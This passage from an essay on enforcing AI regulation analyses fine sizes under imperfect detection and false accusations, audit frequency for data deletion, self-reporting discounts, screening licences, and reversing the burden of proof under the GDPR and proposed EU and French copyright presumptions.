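A developer that cared only about money would still lie. The separate penalty has doubled the expected cost of the violation, but honesty would be the cheapest choice only if the chance of exposure were above 50%.

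Whistleblowers could raise the chance of exposure enough to make lying more expensive than admitting the violation. If 20 employees know that the answer is false, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Lying would then cost €128 million on average. Real employees influence each other, and a company can limit how many people know, so the true chance could be much lower. Still, protecting whistleblowers makes both the original violation and the lie riskier.

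The regulator also has to ask precise questions. If it asks a developer to describe its data sources, the developer may truthfully answer "publicly available web pages" even if some of those pages hosted pirated books. If it asks whether anyone at the company downloaded files from a named pirate library, the developer has to admit it, deny it or refuse to answer. A false denial is hard to excuse as an honest mistake, which matters because Article 101 requires intent or negligence and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

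## Setting fines when violations are hard to detect

The less often a regulator catches violations, the larger its fines have to be to deter them. The theory behind this largely goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by training on data it has no right to use, and the regulator catches 5% of such violations. A fine of $500 million would cost the developer only $25 million on average, so the violation would still be profitable. The fine has to be at least $50 million divided by 0.05, or $1 billion.

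Fines are often much rarer than that. Lin and colleagues cite figures showing that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, and many of those fines were later cut. If 1.3% were also the chance of being fined for a violation, a fine would have to be 77 times the gain. The real chance could be higher or lower, because some of the companies investigated were presumably innocent and some violators were never investigated.

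### Adding false accusations

Becker's rule needs a correction if the regulator sometimes fines innocent developers. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, the correction is credited to the economist Ivan Png. If the false positive rate is α, the detection probability β and the fine F, a developer that complies expects to pay αF. A developer that violates the rule gains g and expects to pay βF. Complying is at least as good if αF ≤ βF − g, which means

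F ≥ g / (β − α).

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because a developer that might be fined even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the rule. If violators and compliant developers are equally likely to be fined, no fine is large enough to deter violations. This is true for any training choice that regulators can't identify from the available evidence.

| Detection probability | False positive rate | Smallest fine that deters a $50 million gain | Expected cost to an innocent developer |
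|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 1% | $1.79 billion | $17.9 million |
| 5% | 1% | $1.25 billion | $12.5 million |
| 8.8% | 1% | $641 million | $6.4 million |
| 90% | 1% | $56 million | $0.6 million |

Banaei and colleagues measured the rates of 3.8% and 8.8% for single documents, using a nearly identical reference model.

The smallest sufficient fine costs an innocent developer αF = g / (β/α − 1) on average, which for a given g depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Suppose the regulator investigates 10% of developers and finds against half of the guilty ones and a tenth of the innocent ones, which gives the 5% and 1% in the table. Doubling the number of investigations doubles both rates. The necessary fine falls to $625 million, but an innocent developer still expects to lose $12.5 million. If the regulator instead improves its test so that it finds against only 2% of the innocent developers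 it investigates, their expected loss falls to $2.1 million.

More investigations with smaller fines still help innocent developers in one way, because a 2% chance of losing $625 million is easier to survive than a 1% chance of losing $1.25 billion. Polinsky and Shavell show that if companies care only about their average losses, the cheapest policy is to set the highest possible fine and investigate rarely, even if the regulator makes mistakes. If companies also dislike risk, the best fine is usually lower, and false accusations can lower it much further, since innocent companies often far outnumber guilty ones.

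If a fine deterred every violation, only innocent developers would pay it. With 200 compliant developers and a false positive rate of 1%, about two would each have to pay $1.25 billion. A developer that expected to earn $10 million from a model would be better off not releasing it, because its expected loss from false accusations would be $12.5 million. Other developers might take excessive precautions, such as removing legally licensed news articles that a test could mistake for pirated copies.

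An enforcement agency may not take these costs into account. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study institutions such as lenders that check whether applicants have faked information. Applicants respond only to the detection probability multiplied by the penalty, so many combinations of the two deter them equally well. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, but taking that harm into account favors more checking and milder penalties. An AI regulator that pays for its own tests but doesn't bear the harm its mistakes cause would have much the same incentive.

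Repeated inspections can raise the probability of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control it inspects. One audit has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. Ignoring false positives, the fine needed to deter a violation that gains the company $50 million falls from $156 million with one audit to $73 million with three. Repeated audits can catch a fault that the auditor overlooked or that was in a control it didn't inspect, but not a violation that leaves no trace.

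### Legal limits and limited assets

Under the EU AI Act's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover, the Commission could fine a company $1.25 billion only if its turnover were at least about $42 billion. A turnover of $1.9 billion would be enough for a fine of $56 million. California's limit of $1 million per violation can't deter a single violation worth $50 million, even if detection is certain. The state would have to prove at least 50 separate violations, or rely on other losses such as damage to the company's reputation.

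A company also can't pay more than it has, so a $1.25 billion fine on a start-up with $100 million is in practice a $100 million fine. To deter that start-up from a violation that would gain it $50 million, the regulator would need a detection probability at least 50 percentage points above its false positive rate.

Some authorities link the fine to the violator's gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. A fine of ten times the gain deters a violation if β exceeds α by at least 10 percentage points, however large the gain. But a regulator would struggle to calculate the gain from a hidden training choice, because nobody outside the company knows what the lawful alternative would have cost.

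Regulators can also punish a risky act instead of waiting for harm. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters as much as a $10 million fine for a spill, and more companies can afford it. Skipping a privacy safeguard is similar, but the act is often much harder to detect than the harm. Anyone may notice a chatbot revealing a phone number, but only internal records may show whether the company added noise during training.

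### Discounts for developers that report themselves

Offering a lower fine to developers that confess can save a regulator much of the work of detecting violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes a second benefit of confession, that the offender faces a penalty that is certain instead of a small chance of a much larger one.

Suppose the full fine is $1.3 billion, the detection probability 5% and the false positive rate 1%. The regulator charges developers $64 million if they report a violation before it investigates, and doesn't fine them again. A developer that could gain $50 million has three options:

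- If it complies, it expects to lose $13 million to false accusations.
- If it violates the rule and reports itself, it loses $14 million.
- If it violates the rule and stays silent, it expects to lose $15 million.

Complying is the best option, but a developer that has already broken the rule, perhaps because an employee used the wrong dataset, does better by confessing than by staying silent. Confessing cuts the fine by about 95%, but violations still aren't profitable. If the regulator charged only $30 million for a confessed violation, developers could break the rule, confess and keep $20 million.

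A company with only $500 million would expect to lose $25 million by staying silent, so it wouldn't pay $64 million to confess. To get a confession, the regulator would have to charge less than $25 million, which would make the violation profitable. A discount also doesn't help when tests never detect the violation, because a guilty developer is then no more likely to be fined than an innocent one and has no reason to confess unless it fears a whistleblower.

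### Setting fines without knowing how a developer will respond

A regulator also has to guess how much a fine matters to a company. Yaghini and colleagues model this problem as a repeated game between a model builder, a privacy regulator and a fairness regulator. The regulators set a limit ε on privacy loss and a limit γ on how differently the model may treat groups of people. The builder wants an accurate model and chooses the one that minimises

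loss = error + λ_p C_p max(0, ε̂ − ε) + λ_f C_f max(0, γ̂ − γ).

Here ε̂ and γ̂ are the regulators' estimates of the model's actual privacy loss and unfairness, and C_p and C_f are the fines for each unit above the limits. A builder pays nothing for a model within both limits, and the fine grows in proportion to the excess. With a flat fine, a builder slightly over the limit would have no reason to avoid going far over it.

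The numbers λ_p and λ_f convert fines into an equivalent amount of error, and only the builder knows them. Suppose the privacy limit is ε = 3. A compliant model would have an error of 12%, while a model with ε = 8 would have an error of 9%. At a fine of 1 per unit of ε above the limit, the builder would pay 5 for the second model. If λ_p is 0.01, that fine equals five percentage points of error, which brings the second model's total to 14%, so the builder complies. If λ_p is 0.005, the total is 11.5%, so the builder breaks the rule and pays the fine. Doubling the fine would raise that total to 14%, and the builder would comply.

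Yaghini and colleagues propose that the regulator estimate λ_p by training its own models on its own data. The regulator compares pairs of models that are equally fair but differ in privacy, and divides the difference in error by the difference in the fine. For the two models above, this gives 0.03 / 5 = 0.006. They averaged over many pairs of image classifiers and estimated 0.01 for privacy and 0.3 for fairness.

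This calculation assumes that the builder is indifferent between the two models in each pair. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when privacy is added, but not how much a particular company minds that loss. Two companies with the same technology would get the same estimate, even if one had billions in cash and the other was close to bankruptcy. The estimate is best used as a starting point.

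The regulators can correct a bad estimate by raising the fines until the builder complies. In one simulation, they started with both fines at 1, and many games ended with a fairness violation. Raising both to 3 eliminated the fairness violations but left larger privacy violations, which disappeared when the regulators raised the privacy fine to 4.5. In some games, however, combining a very large privacy fine with a small fairness fine made the models' privacy slightly worse, because the objectives interact.

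The results also depended on whether the regulators announced their limits before the builder trained a model or the builder chose first. In a task of classifying faces by gender, ε was 4.0 lower on average when the regulators moved first. ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result, and raising ε by 4 makes that limit e^4, or about 55, times as high. When the builder moved first, its models were about five percentage points more accurate and answered about five percentage points more of the queries. The first mover probably has an advantage because the players then adjust the settings in small steps, so the starting point influences where they finish.

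### Whether the regulator can copy the developer's trade-off

The regulator's own models are informative only if its data resembles the builder's. Yaghini and colleagues argue that the two datasets needn't be the same, as long as they are large samples from the same source. They tested this with two public collections of face photographs, giving FairFace to the regulators and UTKFace to the builder. The builder's models were about 2% more accurate, but privacy and fairness followed similar paths for both, and the builder generally met the limits.

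That test is fairly easy because both collections contain labelled faces and both sides trained models for the same task. A regulator of language models often doesn't know what kind of data the developer used, let alone have a similar sample. It also couldn't afford to train dozens of large models to find the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Yaghini and colleagues found that the trade-off differs between tasks, so fines based on small models or on another task could easily be too high or too low.

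Estimating the size of the violation is even harder. The formula for the fine uses ε̂, which the players in the simulations calculate from models they trained themselves. A real auditor would usually have only a lower bound. For example, the highest audit result Modi and colleagues got for models with a proved ε of 10 was 3.46. If the limit were 3, the regulator would fine the developer for an excess of 0.46 instead of 7, about a fifteenth of the intended amount. Raising the fine per unit could make up for this on average, but developers whose violations happened to be easy to audit would pay far more than others.

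### How many tests an auditor should run

Lin and colleagues ask how often an auditor should check whether a company has deleted people's data from a model. The company chooses ε, which here measures how lax the deletion is. Stricter deletion makes the model less accurate. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, at a cost of c each, and fines the company p if it fails any of them.

Each test has a probability of about e^(−ε) of missing the remaining influence of the data. That is 90% for ε = 0.1 and 37% for ε = 1. If the tests are independent, the chance that all m of them miss it is e^(−mε). The auditor's expected income from fines, minus the cost of testing, is therefore

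p(1 − e^(−mε)) − mc.

One more test adds about pεe^(−mε) to the expected income. This amount shrinks as m grows, because the earlier tests have probably caught the company already. The auditor should stop when it equals the cost of the test, c. Solving pεe^(−mε) = c gives

m = (1/ε) ln(pε/c).

If ε is below c/p, even the first test costs more than it brings in, so the auditor doesn't test at all. When the auditor follows this rule, the detection probability is 1 − c/(pε). For a fine 100 times the cost of a test, the results are:

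| Laxity of deletion (ε) | Best number of tests | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 34.7 | 50% |
| 0.027 | 36.8 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 32.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 98% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |

The number of tests rises until ε reaches e × c/p, about 0.027, and then falls. When deletion is very careful, violations are too hard to detect for testing to be worth the cost. A few tests are enough to detect very careless deletion.

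More requests for deletion can have the same effect. Deleting more data damages the model more, so the company deletes less thoroughly to limit the damage. With the constants from Lin and colleagues' simulations and a fine 100 times the cost of a test, a company that must delete 2% of its data chooses an ε of about 0.02, and the auditor runs 34 tests. If the company must delete 10%, it chooses an ε of about 0.1 and the auditor runs only 24 tests, but the detection probability rises from 47% to 90%.

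Lin and colleagues compare this prediction with policy in China and Europe. China has steep fines and probably many deletion requests, and its 2025 rules call for less frequent audits. The Netherlands and Sweden, where fines are milder, have increased audits as requests have risen. The pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because it covers only three countries and they differ in many other ways.

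### Why higher fines have less effect

Because the accuracy lost through deletion is proportional to 1/ε, tightening ε from 1 to 0.5 costs one unit of accuracy, from 0.5 to 0.25 costs two, and from 0.25 to 0.125 costs four. Each further improvement needs a larger increase in the fine. For a company deleting 2% of its data, the equations give these results:

| Fine, as a multiple of the cost of one test | Company's choice of ε |
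|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.08 |

Raising the fine from 1 to 2 lowers ε by 0.5, while raising it from 10 to 20 lowers ε by only 0.07. Lin and colleagues call this saturation and conclude that very high fines impose costs on society without improving compliance much. The absolute change in ε is a better measure of what people gain than the percentage change. Each doubling of the fine in the table cuts ε by almost half, but lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.08 changes the limit on the ratio of probabilities only from 1.16 to 1.09.

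Higher fines have different effects in other models. In the classic inspection game, the inspector and the company choose at the same time. A higher penalty makes companies more careful at first, so the inspector checks less often, and violations return to their old level. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews this "paradox of penalties" and the laboratory experiments on it. In the experiments, higher penalties reduced inspections but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

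The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Das and colleagues study an agency that does this when auditing people who claim benefits, and prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can never make the agency worse off. This result is compatible with saturation, because raising a fine can have less and less effect without doing any harm. It also suggests that regulators should commit to inspection rates before raising fines.

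### Announced and unannounced inspections

Lin and colleagues compare an auditor who keeps the number of tests secret with one who announces it before the company deletes the data. By the auditor's own measure, announcing works at least as well as secrecy, because the auditor can announce the same number it would have chosen in secret and the company will respond in the same way. The auditor can usually do better by announcing a different number.

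Without an announcement, the auditor can't influence the company's decision, so it tests until another test isn't worth its cost. An announcement lets it consider how the company will react. In simulations with a fine 20 times the cost of a test, the announcement improved the auditor's result by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%.

But the auditor's measure combines income from fines, minus costs, with the quality of deletion. If the auditor gives enough weight to income, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret. It then saves money and collects more in fines, but the company carries out people's deletion requests less thoroughly. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer of money with no value to society in itself. A regulator that shares this view should be cautious about concluding that announced audits are better.

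Announcing the number of inspections is also different from announcing their dates. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on illegal sales of hake. The experiment varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether their schedule was predictable. Vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement, apparently because they had learned when to expect an inspector. An AI company that knew an inspection date could similarly move files or prepare a set of harmless records.

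*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for surprise visits at AI companies because inspectors are more likely to see normal working conditions. It also warns that companies may need time to vet inspectors and set up secure devices, and might have to interrupt a large training run. Companies may therefore refuse surprise visits unless the law requires them. A regulator could combine advance notice with surprise by announcing how many training runs it will check and choosing the runs and dates at random.

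An announcement also has to be believable. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that learns from experience whether its inspector has the capacity to inspect. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that the regulator can audit it in 30% of years or in only 5%. After four years without an audit, it should put the probability of the 5% rate at 77%. A regulator that announced the 30% rate and then failed to audit would lose much of the deterrent effect, even if it never changed the fine.

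### What the deletion tests can really detect

Lin and colleagues assume that every test is as powerful as theory allows and that tests of the same model make independent errors. They acknowledge that errors could be correlated in practice, which would make extra tests less useful. Their own definition of deletion leads to a more serious problem. It limits every possible test of the adjusted model, including a procedure that combines the results of many smaller tests. As in privacy audits, and ignoring δ, any such procedure must satisfy

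β ≤ e^ε α.

If ε is 0.1 and the whole procedure has a false positive rate of 5%, its detection probability can't exceed 5.5%. The formula for the best number of tests gives 90% for the same ε. Its figure is higher because Lin and colleagues calculate each test's power from another limit in the definition, which is much looser when false positives are rare. They also treat each test as independent evidence about how the model was made, but 23 tests run on one model aren't independent.

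At ε = 0.1, with a detection probability of 5.5% and a false positive rate of 5%, a fine would have to be about $9.5 billion to deter a gain of $50 million. But the deleted data has almost no influence on the model at that level, so deterring these violations matters less. If deletion is very lax, at ε = 3, a test with the same false positive rate could in theory detect up to 95% of violations, although real tests may do much worse.

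The model also leaves out fines for innocent companies. The auditor fines a company that fails any test. If each test had a 5% false positive rate and the errors really were independent, a company that had deleted everything perfectly would have a 69% chance of failing at least one of 23 tests. Even a company that does better than required can be fined. In the simulations, the auditor orders companies that fail a test to reduce ε to 0.1, but the company in the earlier example that had already reduced it to 0.02 would still have a 47% chance of a fine.

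The auditor would also need to know how much accuracy the company loses by deleting data, the kind of private information that Yaghini and colleagues' regulator has to estimate. Lin and colleagues measured that loss on a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights, so their numbers can't be applied to a large language model. Their finding that auditors should take a company's reaction into account is more likely to hold for one than any particular number of tests.

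An auditor could get independent results by having the company repeat both training and data deletion several times, with fresh random choices each time. This would require the company's code, data and computing power, and it would test the deletion procedure rather than the released model.

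## Making developers prove compliance

Fines deter violations only if the regulator can detect them. A regulator can instead require developers to prove that they complied, and treat any developer that can't as if it had broken the rule. Lawyers call this reversing the burden of proof. It makes most sense when the developer can produce the evidence far more easily than anyone else, as it can for evidence of what was in its training data.

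Reversing the burden of proof also changes who suffers from mistakes. In the earlier example of 200 developers, 20 of whom had used a forbidden dataset, a test flagged 12 offenders and 9 innocent developers. Suppose the regulator demands records instead. If 10% of the innocent developers can't produce convincing records and 10% of the offenders can fake them, the regulator will penalise 18 of the 20 offenders, but also 18 of the 180 innocent developers.

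### A licence that only compliant developers want

Singh and colleagues propose a scheme in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and then chooses a licence. The licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a fixed cap, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer whose model breaks the rule can't expect to earn back the fee, while every compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence. Developers usually know their own models better than the regulator does, so those that expect to fail should stay out.

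If a developer must pay a $15 million fee to have its model tested, and would earn $250 million from a licence if the model passes and nothing if it fails, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is above 15/250, or 6%. The regulator therefore needs a test that no non-compliant model has more than a 6% chance of passing. A compliant developer with an 80% chance would expect to earn $200 million before the fee. Unlike in most enforcement, the regulator starts by assuming that the developer has not complied.

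A licence can also grow or shrink with each test case. If a rule requires more than 80% accuracy, the developer's permitted earnings after n cases are

fee × (1 + λ(h₁ − 0.8)) × … × (1 + λ(hₙ − 0.8)), up to the cap.

Here h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer chooses λ, the size of its bet. With λ = 0.5, each right answer raises the earnings by 10% and each wrong one cuts them by 40%. For a model with exactly 80% accuracy, these changes cancel out on average. If the model gets 90 of 100 cases right, the developer ends up with 32 times its fee, which exceeds the cap in the example above. If the model gets 80 right, the developer ends up with less than 8% of the fee.

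Singh and colleagues tried a related licence on models that classify photographs of birds. In the training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a developer with an ordinarily trained model couldn't recover the fee, while one with a model trained to do well on its worst group reached the cap. But the regulator had defined the forbidden models as mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing, so the non-compliant developer was unusually easy to exclude.

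The model assumes that developers act rationally and care only about their average earnings. It also assumes that the regulator can cap those earnings, a power well beyond the inspections and fines in current AI laws. A developer that expected to profit in another country might pay the fee even if its AI model was likely to fail.

### Why some rules can't be enforced this way

Singh and colleagues prove that licences can separate compliant from non-compliant developers exactly when the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a model. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed if it includes its boundary.

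A rule that protects two groups of people can easily break this condition. Suppose a model must be right more than 80% of the time for each group. Model A scores 95% for the first group and 75% for the second, and model B scores 75% and 95%, so both fail. If the developer picks one of them at random for each user, the service scores 85% for both groups and passes.

Under any licence, the random service's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. If A would earn $10 million and B $14 million, the random service would earn $12 million on average, less than the $15 million fee. To make entry worthwhile for this service, the regulator would have to let A or B earn more than the fee, which would admit a non-compliant model. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, no compliant model can be an average of non-compliant ones. For each compliant model, the regulator can then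 score the evidence in a way that gives that model a higher expected score than any non-compliant model, and rescale the score into a licence.

Checklists often have the same problem, because a developer that fails any item is non-compliant, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is for the regulator to treat every mixture of failing models as failing too. For example, a model that scores 100% for one group and 80% for the other fails the original rule, as does a model with the reverse scores, and mixing them gives 90% for each group. If the regulator tests the two groups equally, a model then needs an average above 90%, which excludes half the score combinations that satisfy the original rule.

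The regulator can also replace the rule with one based on a weighted average, such as requiring an average accuracy above 80%. This keeps every compliant developer in the market but admits models A and B, which the original rule was meant to exclude.

| Accuracy for the two groups | Above 80% for each group | Average above 90% | Average above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
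| 85% and 85% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 95% and 90% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The difficulty shrinks if the regulator bases earnings on the overall result of a long test instead of setting them case by case. It could test the model on 1,000 people from each group and allow the developer to earn $250 million only if the model is right for at least 825 in both. A model with 80% accuracy or less for either group would have at most about a 3% chance of passing, which is too low to justify the fee, while one with 85% accuracy for both would have a 98% chance. Developers whose models are only just above 80% would still stay out, though a longer test would let more of them in.

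The random service would also pass this test. That is fine if the regulator cares only about the service's accuracy for each group. But if the regulator objects to combining two unfair models, the test can't detect this, because a single model with 85% accuracy for both groups would produce the same results. The regulator would have to reject both kinds of service or inspect the company's system.

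The theorem covers only rules about what a model outputs. If one developer trains on licensed books and another on pirated copies of the same books, and their models give the same answers, any licence based on those answers offers both developers the same expected earnings, so either both enter or neither does. To enforce a rule about training data, compute or deletion, a regulator must also demand evidence about the training itself.

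### Documenting that a model is anonymous

European privacy law already makes developers prove compliance to some extent. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data properly. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a reason to claim that its model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to assess such claims.

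The European Data Protection Board says a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board wants authorities to examine the developer's documents, including those on how it selected and cleaned the data, any use of differential privacy, and the results of tests such as membership inference and extraction.

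If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority doesn't have to extract anyone's data from the model first. Any uncertainty left after testing therefore counts against the developer rather than the people whose data it used.

A differential privacy proof would be strong evidence if training records showed that the developer ran the procedure the proof covers. But the Board didn't put a number on "insignificant", so developers can't tell in advance how much evidence is enough, and national authorities could reach different conclusions about similar models.

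### Presuming that a developer used a work

Authors have the same difficulty proving that a developer trained on their work, and European lawmakers want to shift that burden too. On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament approved a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption, which a developer could overturn with evidence. If a developer didn't fully meet the resolution's transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had used the protected works. A developer that lost such a case would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs.

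The transparency requirements include an itemised list of every protected work used in training. The AI Act's public summary requires far less detail, so a developer that fully complied with the Act could still face the presumption. Copyright covers most web pages, so a full list could have billions of entries.

The resolution isn't binding, and the European Commission hasn't agreed to propose a presumption. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promises only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help copyright owners get information.

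France has gone further, but its bill isn't law yet. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, gave a generally favourable opinion in March (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. The National Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*), but the full Assembly ran out of time the next day before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

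Under the Senate's version, courts in civil disputes would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then try to prove otherwise. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, defends the idea, arguing that secrecy about training data leaves copyright owners without an effective remedy.

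One plausible clue is a low standard for shifting the burden of proof to a developer. If a publisher ran a membership test with a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 articles that the developer had never used, the test would flag about 100. A court that accepted each result as a clue would make the developer prove that it had not used any of those 100 articles. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, called the standard particularly low and proposed requiring several serious clues that point the same way. Long passages reproduced word for word would be much better grounds for shifting the burden than a membership test, because a model that was not trained on a long passage almost never reproduces it.

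The French and European proposals also give developers different incentives. Under the Parliament's version, a developer can avoid the presumption by disclosing everything. In France, *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have similarly exempted developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but it failed, so publishing a summary brings no automatic protection. The rejection is understandable, since the summary is too general to show whether a developer used a particular book.

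Presuming that a developer used an article wouldn't settle whether the use was illegal. European copyright law allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out, so a developer could admit using the article and still win the case.

### When silence is bad news

Regulators can also draw conclusions from what developers choose not to disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained the reasoning in 1981. For example, ten developers might have licensed 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their training data, and all be able to prove their figures for free. If none of them discloses anything, an outsider will assume that each has licensed the average, 55%. Those with 60% or more then gain by disclosing. Once they do, the average for the rest is 30%, so the developers with 40% and 50% disclose too. This continues until only the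 developer with 10% stays silent, and an outsider can then infer its figure.

The argument breaks down when disclosure is costly. Suppose the developers' figures are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that each percentage point in an outsider's estimate is worth $1 million to a developer. If proving a figure costs $30 million, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets, a developer will disclose only if its figure is more than 30 points above the average of the silent ones. If everyone below t stays silent, that average is t/2, so

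t − t/2 = 30,

and t is 60%. Every developer below 60% stays silent, and outsiders assume 30% for all of them.

Missing records cause a different problem, which the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but a quarter of developers have no usable records, whatever their true figures. In equilibrium, developers with records stay silent if their figure is below 33%. Half of the silent developers then have no records and average 50%, and the other half are hiding figures that average 17%, so an outsider's best estimate for any silent developer is 33%. This is unfair to a developer that licensed 90% of its data but kept no records, and it benefits one that licensed only 5%.

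Outsiders may not be suspicious enough when a developer doesn't disclose something. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people underestimated how bad undisclosed information was, so participants with bad news often gained by withholding it.

Lawmakers can remove the advantage of staying silent by creating a legal presumption of the worst about every developer that can't produce evidence. But this also punishes honest developers without records. Lawmakers can reduce this unfairness by requiring developers to keep records from the start of training, so that a missing record is a violation or at least the developer's own fault. That requirement can't help developers that trained their models before it existed.

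French law may even require developers to destroy some of the evidence. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 25*, points out that anyone who relies on the French exception for data mining must delete the copied data afterwards, and argues that developers therefore can't supply the proof. They can't produce the copies, but they could keep a list of the web addresses they collected from and hashes of the files. These records would help a developer show that it never visited a publisher's website. They would be weaker evidence that a novel was absent from the training data, because another site might have hosted a copy with a different hash.

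### The burden on small developers

Proving compliance takes a larger share of a small company's turnover than of a large one's. If answering one copyright claim takes €20,000 in legal fees and searches, 500 claims cost €10 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could easily pay that, but a start-up might go bankrupt even if it won every case. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that the French bill would require developers to do the impossible by proving a negative, encourage lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The French developer Mistral and the industry body Afnum also oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

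Industry groups have also said that some models could disappear from France, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they gave no examples. Companies that lobby against a rule have a reason to exaggerate the harm it would do. The difficulty of proving a negative is a more convincing objection, especially for older models whose developers had no reason to keep detailed records.

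The Senate's presumption covers providers of AI systems as well as models. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could therefore have to prove what was not in training data it has never seen. It could ask the model's developer to agree by contract to supply the evidence, but it may not have enough bargaining power.

Singh and colleagues' licences would be hard on small companies for another reason. A compliant developer with an 80% chance of passing still has a 20% chance of losing its $15 million fee. The regulator could offer a smaller licence with a fee of $150,000 and a cap of $2.5 million. The ratio of fee to cap is the same, so a developer with at most a 6% chance of passing still has nothing to gain, while a compliant start-up risks much less. The start-up could move to a larger licence as it grew.

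Relief for small developers can also weaken claimants' position, since many authors are poorer than any AI company and can't afford technical tests or long lawsuits. The Commission's template for training summaries offers modest relief by letting small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of the domains they scraped, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer, instead of the usual 10%. Lawmakers could similarly require stronger clues before applying a presumption to a small developer, or accept a standard log of data sources as an initial answer to a claim. A complete exemption would be riskier, because a large company could then train on synthetic text from a small developer that didn't have to account for its own data.
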